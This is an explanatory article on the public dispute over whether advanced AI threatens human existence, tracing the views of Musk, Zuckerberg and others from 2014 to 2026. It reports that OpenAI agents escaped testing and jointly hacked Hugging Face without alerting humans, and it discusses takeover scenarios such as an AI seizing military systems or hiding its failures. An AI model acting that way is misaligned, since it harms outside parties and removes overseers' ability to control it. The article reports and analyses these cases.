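# Public figures' disagreement over whether advanced AI threatens human existence

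## What the dispute is about

Prominent people in technology, science and politics disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of control over its future. In an early public clash in July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), called it "pretty irresponsible" to "drum up these doomsday scenarios" after a viewer brought up Elon Musk's fear of AI, CTV News reported. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited" (Vanian, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*).

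The two remarks do not really address each other. Zuckerberg disliked the tone of the warnings, and in a post that week he pointed to what AI might do for health care and self-driving cars. Musk questioned Zuckerberg's competence. Someone could accept every benefit Zuckerberg hoped for and still share Musk's fear. Many more people have since joined the dispute, and Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) sorts them into several factions instead of two sides. Much of the confusion arises because people use the same words to answer different questions.

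### What counts as an existential threat

An existential threat, or existential risk, is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, a paper of 2002, defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Most of the weight rests on "permanently". Bostrom counted a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. So a person can deny that AI is an existential threat and still expect it to do terrible damage. (Read strictly, Bostrom's wording might not cover a world in which machines flourish after humans have gone, since the machines would also be intelligence that began on Earth. The public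 dispute is about humans.)

Most of the harm that AI does now falls well short of threatening human existence. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* uses the term "crisis risks" for events that could cause panic and even deaths without ending civilization. Its examples include Iran's use of Anthropic's AI to attack American ships and a possible wave of cyberattacks on websites that run on ageing code. Job losses and biased automated decisions are a separate kind of harm. *Doomsday tech* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, notes that some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from both. That complaint is about priorities, so it could be fair even if extinction were a real possibility.

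People often apply arguments about one harm to another. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed. If he is right, that is a good reason to worry less about unemployment. He also thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction, but that claim needs a separate argument because job creation has no bearing on it.

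Misuse, in which a person deliberately does harm with AI, is harder to classify. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone would have caused an existential catastrophe by misuse. Whether a threat is existential therefore depends on how bad and how lasting the outcome is, whoever or whatever causes it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the best-known voices on AI safety, told AFP that he thinks human misuse poses a higher risk in the next year or two than AI acting on its own. His extinction scenarios concern later and much more capable systems.

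Reporters easily confuse the two routes. Musk has described an AI whose only task is to maximize the value of an investment portfolio. It sells consumer stocks short, buys defence stocks and starts a war. Vanian summarized this as AI "used unethically", but the investors in Musk's story ask only for profit, and the system pursues it in a way they would never have approved.

### Four questions in one quarrel

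Public arguments about the threat run together at least four questions:

1. Can anyone build a superintelligence, and if so, when?
2. Could people control it?
3. How bad would it be if they failed?
4. What should companies and governments do now?

Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Russell, a scientist who is worried about the risk, stressed to AFP that existential fears do not concern current systems. GZERO Media likewise observes that no AI is yet better than most humans at most tasks, and takes this as a reason to doubt that a "godlike computer" is about to wipe out humanity. The two largely agree about current AI but disagree about how much can be inferred from it about the years ahead.

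Much then depends on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. If this process can run quickly, superintelligence could arrive soon even if today's systems are far from it. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes early signs of the process have appeared, as AI systems increasingly help researchers build the next generation. Helping researchers falls short of replacing them, though, so people who accept Amodei's observation can still disagree about whether AI systems will ever build better ones without human researchers.

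Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. If people can switch off a misaligned system, they can treat the misalignment as a fault to repair, so the fear is of a misaligned system that they cannot switch off.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how this could happen without any malice in the machine. He had in mind programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours, beat the people who had written them. Once a machine learns, its designer no longer follows many of the steps it takes to reach its conclusions. If it also works faster than people can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until too late. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity,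 whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere in time, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really desire.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rejects a central part of the modern worry. He argues that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Wiener's factory example illustrates how a badly chosen goal and a slow supervisor can be enough to cause some failures, even if the machine has no survival instinct or plan.

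How bad a failure of control would be is a separate question, because control can fail without causing a catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. That was a serious failure of control, but it did not cause a catastrophe. The claim that such a failure could lead to extinction needs a further argument. Russell argues that a future AI might treat humans as an obstacle to its goals and spread new pathogens, or provoke a nuclear war by hacking early warning systems. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had to be specific, he also mentioned a new virus, along with hacking attacks on critical infrastructure. GZERO Media found his answer vague and considered that a reason for doubt.

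Russell's reply, given to AFP, is that chimpanzees probably could not list all the ways humans might wipe them out, and that people are in the same position with a superintelligence. The comparison explains why a true warning might lack detail, but it cannot show that the warning is true, because a false one would lack detail too. The case therefore has to rest on the reasons for expecting superintelligence and for expecting to lose control of it.

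### p(doom)

People often give their answer as a single number called p(doom), their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These numbers are seldom comparable because the event and time span vary by speaker. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade, Geo News reports. He was referring to the death of all humans, so his estimate excludes permanent disempowerment and anything after that decade. GZERO Media reported his estimate as "somewhere around a 10% chance", which is a slightly different claim.

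Even a carefully stated figure hides its parts. Leaving misuse aside, p(doom) by a given date is roughly the chance that someone builds superintelligence by then, multiplied by the chance that people would lose control of it, multiplied by the chance that the loss would be existential. Take two imaginary forecasters. One thinks superintelligence unlikely but lethal if it escapes control, and the other thinks it certain but fairly manageable:

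| | Someone builds it | People then lose control | The loss is existential | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Forecaster B | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

They report the same number and disagree at every step. News about faster progress ought to alarm A and leave B unmoved.

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls p(doom) percentages "absolutely unscientific". He has a point, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate how often they cause disaster. Such a figure is best read as a measure of how worried someone is, and it is more useful when the speaker also gives the separate probabilities behind it.

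### How the answers come apart

People also disagree about what to do now. The Indian Express lists several questions: whether AI has become dangerous enough to justify slowing its progress, whether voluntary promises by companies are enough, whether governments should impose restrictions, and whether an American slowdown makes sense if China does not accept a similar one. Knowing how dangerous a person thinks AI is isn't enough to tell how they would answer these questions.

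Amodei is alarmed by AI but also builds it. He wants companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that alignment and security work can catch up, but he says explicitly that he does not want to stop. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) reports that critics call this hypocrisy. Whether or not they are right about Amodei, his position is consistent if he thinks someone will build the technology anyway. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, shares Amodei's alarm but wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time.

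People who are calm about extinction also differ in their views. GZERO Media is calm mainly because it thinks the necessary technology does not exist yet, but it still wants regulation. Abbass thinks the situation is "still controllable" and also wants governments to act. Andreessen is calm even though he expects AI to advance a long way, which he welcomes. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies the chips for most AI developers, calls Amodei's warning of extinction nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), and opposes a slowdown.

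A person's position on AI policy can reveal little about how dangerous they think AI is. In 2026, Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe and citing Meta's decision to delay a product over safety concerns. Someone could agree with him and still think the danger considerable. President Donald Trump has given two reasons for resisting restrictions. He has called the fear that AI could take over the world a "hoax", and he has said that he does not want the United States to come second to China. Even if he came to take the fear seriously, he could still resist restrictions because of competition with China.

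### Where the worry came from

The idea is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing argued that machines able to learn would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that "at some stage" people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Wiener's warning about purposes followed in 1960. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued that since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, a machine better than any human at all such activities could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He sketched this mechanism in 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), and named it in a paper usually dated to 1965. Yet Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opened with the claim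 that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good added that it would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often drop, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. By 1998 Good had lost confidence in that condition. In a third-person note about himself, quoted by the New Statesman (2023), he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, co-founded an institute in 2000 that came to specialize in the danger. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then presented the case at length, describing possible outcomes from extremely good to human extinction.

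### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody can build a superintelligence as a trial and report the result, so the evidence on why these people differ is indirect, and each kind suits a particular question. Public statements establish what someone claimed and when, but are weaker evidence of what they privately believe. Technical arguments are most useful on whether people could control a superintelligence, because readers can check the steps before one exists. Surveys of AI researchers show how opinion is spread among people who know the technology, but not whether the majority is right. Structured debates and forecasting exercises, in which opponents work through each other's reasons, can identify the premise that divides them. If someone changed their mind at a known date, the timing can point to the event that prompted it. Money and ideology may explain why a person finds a view appealing,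 but people on both sides are open to this suspicion. Sceptics say that frightening warnings make AI companies look like powerful investments, while many of those who want to go faster also make their fortunes from AI. Such motives are a reason to check an argument more carefully, but the argument may still be sound.

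## What Musk and Zuckerberg have said and done since 2014

Elon Musk became concerned about the dangers of AI after a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, according to Time's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography. When Hassabis visited his rocket factory, Musk explained that he wanted to reach Mars because a settlement there might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, since machines could surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to watch what it was doing.

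### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Musk began warning publicly about AI in 2014. In August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October, he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and compared its developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon he summons. The line about "summoning the demon" became his best-known remark on the subject, and Afifi-Sabet (2026) presented it as a quote of the day twelve years later in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*. In the same answer, Musk said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level, a less famous position that he pursued for years.

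Two other famous men soon said similar things. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that it could repeatedly improve itself, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, described two periods in answer to a question on Reddit. In the first, machines would do many jobs without being superintelligent, which he expected to be good if people managed it well. A few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern, and he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Neither man did research on AI, so their fame adds nothing to the technical case. Gates's division is still useful for understanding the later quarrel, in much of which Zuckerberg talks about the first period and Musk about the second.

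In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, to fund grants for research on keeping AI beneficial. He had no AI company of his own at the time. That May he met President Obama alone, explained the risk and suggested regulation. By Musk's account, Obama understood but was never going to act.

Musk had fallen out with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and according to Time they argued about AI at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk feared that AI without safeguards would make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence and even consciousness, which he saw as simply the next stage of evolution, and he accused Musk of being biased in favour of his own species. Page disputed whether the outcome would be bad, not how likely it was. Musk, who had been watching DeepMind,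 tried to finance a deal to stop Google from buying it, but Google bought it in January 2014.

Musk and Sam Altman, a software entrepreneur, responded by founding OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would publish its software. Over dinner they had discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big companies would be safer than many independent ones. They chose many, because independent systems could check one another. The choice was odd given that Musk had compared AI with nuclear weapons, which few people want every country to have. Having many systems makes sense if the main fear is a single owner with all the power, but much less sense if the fear is a system that no owner can control, and Musk had both fears.

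### The quarrel of July 2017

In December 2013, Facebook hired Yann LeCun to lead its new AI laboratory. According to a later New York Times report by Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his home in November 2014. LeCun and other colleagues at the dinner tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong about the dangers of AI, but failed. LeCun recalled Musk telling the table that he genuinely believed AI was dangerous.

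In a February 2016 interview with the publisher Mathias Döpfner, Zuckerberg compared people who feared AI to someone in the 1800s who worried that aeroplanes might one day crash. He said that people built planes first and took care of flight safety afterwards, and that nobody would have built one if they had concentrated on safety first.

Musk drew the opposite lesson from aviation when he addressed the National Governors Association in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017. He said governments usually set up a regulatory agency only after bad things happen, the public protests and many years pass. He thought this had been tolerable for car accidents, air crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which harmed some individuals but not society as a whole, whereas AI was a risk to all of civilization. He called for proactive regulation because a government that waited for accidents would act too late if the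 first really serious one destroyed civilization.

Musk did not expect the public to demand regulation. He said people would not know how to react until they saw robots going down the street killing people. He also did not expect companies to hold back on their own, because any that slowed down would fear being crushed by competitors. He argued that only a regulator could tell them all to pause, then let them continue once it was satisfied that they could do so safely. He predicted that companies would complain that such rules would drive the industry to China, and replied that Boeing had not moved there to escape aircraft regulations.

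Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, said he still did not understand what policymakers were supposed to do besides slow things down. Musk answered that the agency should first find out what developers were doing and how fast they were advancing, and only then write rules for public safety. At a festival in Texas in March 2018, he described this more briefly as a public body that has "insight" first and then "oversight".

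Eight days after the governors' meeting, Zuckerberg made his "pretty irresponsible" remark while answering viewers' questions in a livestream from his garden. He argued that AI would greatly improve people's lives within five to ten years. It could prevent car crashes, one of the leading causes of death, and diagnose sick people better. He said that any technology can be used for good or bad, so its makers should take care over what they build and how people will use it. But he had a hard time understanding anyone who wanted to slow down, because he thought that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses.

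Musk was selling cars with driver-assistance software at the time, so he was hardly arguing against AI in cars. Still, Zuckerberg was right that delay could do harm, and the harm can be roughly estimated. Suppose that slowing AI by a year would postpone self-driving cars by a year, and that these cars would prevent all of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths worldwide each year. That is 0.015% of a population of eight billion. In expectation, the delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.015 percentage points. Someone who shares Musk's worry will think a delay could easily do that, while someone who finds the worry absurd will think it would cause certain deaths for no real benefit. Deciding whether to slow AI therefore requires an estimate of the risk as well as the benefits, and Zuckerberg did not offer one. His point that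 any technology can be misused also concerns deliberate harm, whereas Musk mainly feared systems that nobody could control.

Musk's reply on Twitter two days later answered none of this.

### Can a regulator act before anyone understands the danger?

Musk's answer to Ducey deals with part of the problem. A government can set up an agency to study a technology it does not yet understand. It also does not need a theory of superintelligence to make companies report what they are training.

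The second stage is harder because a regulator needs a test of safety before it can let developers proceed, and researchers have not agreed on one for a system more capable than the people testing it. Musk's comparisons with drugs, aviation and cars are little help, because in each case regulators learned from deaths. The United States began to require evidence of safety before a company could sell a new drug in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred people. It created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128. Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in September 2018 that the car industry had fought off rules on seat belts for more than a decade, although the figures were obvious. These cases support his claim that governments act late, but they are poor evidence that governments could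 act early and get it right.

Biology offers a better precedent. In 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of moving genes between organisms. The next year, before anyone knew of any harm from the technique, the National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines for laboratories, then relaxed them as experience accumulated. So rules can come before full understanding if they start strict and are easy to revise. The analogy is limited, because the scientists had largely asked for restraint and the institutes paid for much of the research, while AI companies pay for their own.

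Much depends on whether people will survive AI's early failures and can learn from them. If failures start small and grow, governments can learn from the small ones, as they did with aircraft, and Zuckerberg's remark about planes holds up fairly well. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was a small failure of this kind, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, traces the current debate about a slowdown to OpenAI's disclosure of it. But a system capable enough to be lethal might also be able to hide its failures, and then the small warnings would stop just when people needed them. Musk's case for acting early requires only that this be a real possibility.

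### What they built between 2018 and 2025

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. That September, he told Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down or regulate it, that nobody had listened, and that he had become more fatalistic.

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter that asked all laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. About two weeks before the letter appeared, he had registered a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada, which he announced publicly as xAI in July. Critics thought he had started late and wanted the leading companies to wait for him. His 2017 speech suggests a kinder reading, that if no company can slow down alone without falling behind, a person can ask for a pause that binds everyone and keep building until he gets it. His actions are consistent with both readings.

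Musk and Zuckerberg both attended a closed meeting that Senator Chuck Schumer held for technology executives in Washington in September 2023. Musk told reporters that the industry needed a referee. Zuckerberg said in his prepared remarks that the government was ultimately responsible for balancing the interests at stake. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. In 2024, however, Musk backed California's AI bill SB 1047, while Meta opposed it.

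Musk had an unusual chance to press for a federal regulator in 2025, when he spent four months in the White House, but he used the time to try to cut spending. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) reports that he has since said he should have "gone back and focused on AI a little sooner", but he was talking about his companies. On its first day, the administration he served had revoked the order that required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, a requirement that roughly matched the "insight" he had asked for.

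Musk's estimate of the danger barely changed. On Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he put the chance of a good outcome at about 80% and of annihilation at 20%, according to VietTimes' *Elon Musk dự đoán thế giới “có 20% khả năng bị hủy*. His predicted date for AI surpassing human intelligence changed more. In 2024 he said it might happen as early as the end of 2025, but in February 2025 he still thought it was one or two years away.

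Under Zuckerberg, Meta has built AI and released its Llama models with open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. He made the safety case for open models in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which distinguishes unintentional from intentional harm. He expected open models to be safer against unintentional harm, including the catastrophic scenarios of science fiction, because more people can examine them. On intentional harm by bad actors, he argued that if everyone has models of similar quality, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep criminals and small groups in check.

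This is close to the reasoning behind Musk and Altman's founding of OpenAI. It works best where a defender with more computers can win, as in finding and repairing software flaws before an attacker exploits them, but badly where attack takes far fewer resources than defence, as it might with a new pathogen. And if a company discovers an open-weight model is dangerous, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

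In a July 2025 public letter on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly for now, and that superintelligence was in sight. He wanted everyone to have one that would serve their own goals, and he contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. He also conceded that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, whereas a year earlier he had presented openness as the safer course.

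### Musk in 2026

Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* reports that he kept to his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe, thought "incredible abundance" more likely, and saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. Népszava's *Elon Musk* reports that he also said people probably should not press a stop button even if one existed. His advice was to "enjoy the ride". He recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), so he was not dismissing that incident.

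That same week, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk had a new proposal: rival companies would examine each other's frontier models before release, and the government would step in only as a last resort. In 2017 he had wanted the government to step in first.

Musk explained the change to Isaacson in a podcast interview recorded on 6 August and released on 20 October, according to HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*. He said that setting up an agency and writing rules would take a long time, according to TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*. The slowness of government, which in 2017 was his reason for starting early, had by 2026 become his reason for looking elsewhere. The two positions are consistent if he thinks the time for starting early has passed.

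Musk's substitute would give competitors about a week to test a new model. If they found that it could help someone make a nuclear bomb, its developer would fix it before release. Competitors have the skill and the incentive to find faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them. Musk answers that they would be honest with each other. Yet Kiến Thức's *Elon Musk nói 50% khả năng thế giới là mô phỏng* reports that when Isaacson asked whether he could take the idea to Altman, Musk called Altman unbelievably deceitful. A check before release would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped during testing.

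Musk was as pessimistic as ever about the danger of AI when he spoke with Isaacson. Kolinichenko (2026), in *Маск*, reports that Musk saw some chance that AI would become an existential threat and nothing he could do to stop it. According to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*, he could not imagine humans staying in control if digital intelligence grew to a million times biological intelligence. He said, "I hope AI is nice to us," which Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* treated as a joke. He suggested that people publish fewer dystopian stories about AI, because AI systems train on what is online.

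Musk told Isaacson that he builds AI because he could not stop the industry and would rather take part and try to influence its direction than watch. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a loosely edited Chinese version of the interview, includes his admission that OpenAI, which he had founded to break Google's hold on AI, set off the fiercest race yet when it turned to commerce. He added that people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in the name of safety made the race fiercer still. By his own account, two attempts to make AI safer by taking part had sped up its development. He also said that his company had recently supplied Anthropic with computing power.

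Musk expects xAI to do better because he wants its AI to be truthful and curious. He argues that a curious AI would prefer humanity to continue and spread to other planets, because that is more interesting than a dead universe. Even if he is right, this guarantees very little. He compares future humans to chimpanzees in a forest that people mostly leave alone. Chimpanzees have survived, but they have no say in what happens to the forest. By the definition used here, humanity in that position would have suffered an existential catastrophe.

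On 12 September, Musk posted "Dario is right" in answer to an essay in which Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown. Musk had recorded the interview with Isaacson five weeks earlier, but it was published in October, so anyone going by publication dates would wrongly think that he backed a slowdown and then gave up on it. The Hugging Face disclosure alone does not seem to have changed his mind, since he already knew of it when he told Isaacson that he could not stop AI. By September, though, the head of a leading company was offering to slow down along with its rivals, which was the condition Musk had set in 2017. Three days after the post, Fortune reported that Musk was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet.

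Asked after Jacob Coxon's resignation whether everyone would be dead in ten years, Musk joked that everybody dies some day. He then said that an AI might seize military systems and order a nuclear launch, and that the leading companies should start testing each other's models as soon as possible, perhaps with China taking part, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*. RIA Novosti's *Человечество может оказаться под угрозой из-за развития ИИ, заявил Маск* (2026) reports that, in a podcast the magazine Tablet released on 1 December, he said the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone, or nearly everyone, was above zero. He retold his quarrel with Page as his reason for founding OpenAI, according to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026). He also proposed that AI should aim to maximize humanity's collective freedom of action, according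 to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited translation of the Tablet conversation.

### Zuckerberg in 2026

Zuckerberg had already rejected goals of that kind in a July 2026 interview with the New York Times, saying it was "literally impossible" for a single benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). He also complained that other laboratories' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said the debate needed some realism.

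The claim about alignment is plausible in the sense that people want incompatible things, so no system can satisfy everyone. Someone has to decide whose wishes count, and Zuckerberg proposes giving each person their own AI and keeping power balanced among them. But this balance helps only if each AI does what its owner wants, and giving out more AIs would not address Musk's fear of systems that obey nobody.

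On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg wrote on X, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," and argued that laboratories therefore have a natural incentive to align their models. He added that any laboratory that neglected alignment would fall behind, and that companies face "significant liability" if their models do harm (quoted in ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to improve its safety and security, without first asking anyone else to wait. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places his position close to that of Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants companies to move as fast as they can unless they find that a product is unsafe.

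In the same post, which opposed a slowdown, he endorsed independent evaluators and wanted more of them, from a wider range of organizations. He also wrote that committing most computing power to serving people, "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", was one of the best ways to develop AI safely. This implies that the race is dangerous, but he leaves it to each company to stay out of it.

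### Do customers protect people who are not customers?

Zuckerberg's argument is sound for many kinds of faults. If an agent books the wrong flight or leaks its user's messages, the user notices and leaves, and the company loses money. This works when the person harmed is a customer, the harm is visible, and the customer can still go elsewhere afterwards.

Without the first condition, the incentive can reverse. A fraudster wants an agent that does exactly what he asks, and a company that pleases him aligns its model with him at his victims' expense. The Hugging Face attack had no dissatisfied user, because OpenAI's agents were in a test and the damage fell on an outside company. The other conditions matter more for the existential threat. Customers cannot punish a company for a fault that its model conceals until the model is powerful, and after a permanent loss of control they could not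 switch to another company.

Liability addresses part of this problem, since a victim can sue without having been a customer. Kitson notes that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. A settlement does not prove the claims, but the case suggests that a product can keep an enormous number of users for years while people accuse it of harming them, and that legal consequences may come only long afterwards. After human extinction, there would be no court or plaintiff. Even a lesser disaster could cost far more than a company is worth, and liability beyond that amount gives the company no further reason to be careful.

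The Muse delay is evidence for Zuckerberg's position, because it shows that at least one large company held back a product for safety without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But the delay lasted only months, and Meta decided for itself when Muse was safe enough. Musk's 2017 argument was about a company that would lose the race by waiting, so testing it would require a case in which Meta held back a model even though doing so meant giving up the lead.

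### What each has kept and what has changed

Musk's estimate of the danger has not changed. He still distrusts any single owner of AI and thinks companies can only slow down together. His remedy has changed. He first proposed a government agency and later examination by rivals. He also went from asking for regulation to doubting that anyone could stop AI, and then backed Amodei. These positions don't strictly contradict one another, because a person can doubt that AI can be stopped and still want to slow it down. But his advice to "enjoy the ride" would have been hard to predict from his speech to the governors.

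Zuckerberg has consistently opposed slowing AI development, pointing to what AI will do for ordinary people. In 2017 he talked about its uses in cars and hospitals, and by 2025 he was trying to build superintelligence. His confidence in open-weight models has become more conditional. He used to make a general appeal for care, but now he explains why he thinks companies will be careful. This is some progress, because other people can examine his reasoning.

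### What their words reveal about belief

News reports differ on what Musk said about his 10% to 20% estimate and on what outcome it refers to. IBTimes UK says he repeated the estimate to The Economist, and describes it as the chance of a "severe outcome". Népszava reports only that he did not withdraw the figure, and describes it as the chance of humanity's extermination. Much of what circulated from the later interviews was also translated and edited, so establishing what someone claimed takes care.

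Private remarks are somewhat better evidence of what a speaker believes, because they do less for his public image. At the 2014 dinner, Musk and Zuckerberg each argued the position he took in public, which suggests that both were sincere. The physicist Max Tegmark heard Page accuse Musk of favouring his own species and described it in *Life 3.0* in 2017, long before xAI existed. In a 2016 email released in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". It would be strange to fake that in a private message to colleagues. None of this shows what either man believes now, ten years later.

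Neither man's actions clearly show how dangerous he thinks AI is. Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 brought him no product, which suggests that his concern was sincere, although he could easily afford it. He may have founded xAI because he fears AI and wants some control over it, but he could just as well have done so to own the most valuable technology in the world, or for both reasons. Zuckerberg may be building superintelligence because he thinks extinction is very unlikely, or he may think it fairly likely but expect his competitors to build superintelligence anyway. He doesn't say how likely he thinks extinction is in any of the statements described here.

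## Where company heads, politicians and open letters stand

By December 2026, public figures had taken positions ranging from a permanent legal ban on superintelligence to no slowdown at all. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the ban. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, wants a halt to the training of new models. Dario Amodei wants the law to slow the leading companies without stopping them, and Sam Altman wants a limit on how far machines may surpass people. President Trump is content to let companies regulate themselves, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks the worries are made up.

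Some of these people first took a side by signing a joint statement, but working out what their signatures mean takes some care.

### Five joint statements

The Future of Life Institute, the charity to which Musk had given $10 million, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 1,000 people signed at the start and more than 30,000 eventually, including Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tallinn and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Anyone could sign online, and pranksters briefly added Yann LeCun's name.

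Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran the three leading laboratories, did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause, and no laboratory paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because, as he wrote in Time, six months was far too little.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks to whole societies. This time Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and several hundred others, mostly professors and AI researchers. LeCun and Zuckerberg did not sign, and Musk was not among the first signatories.

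In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It had more than 800 signatures at first and later more than 100,000. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign.

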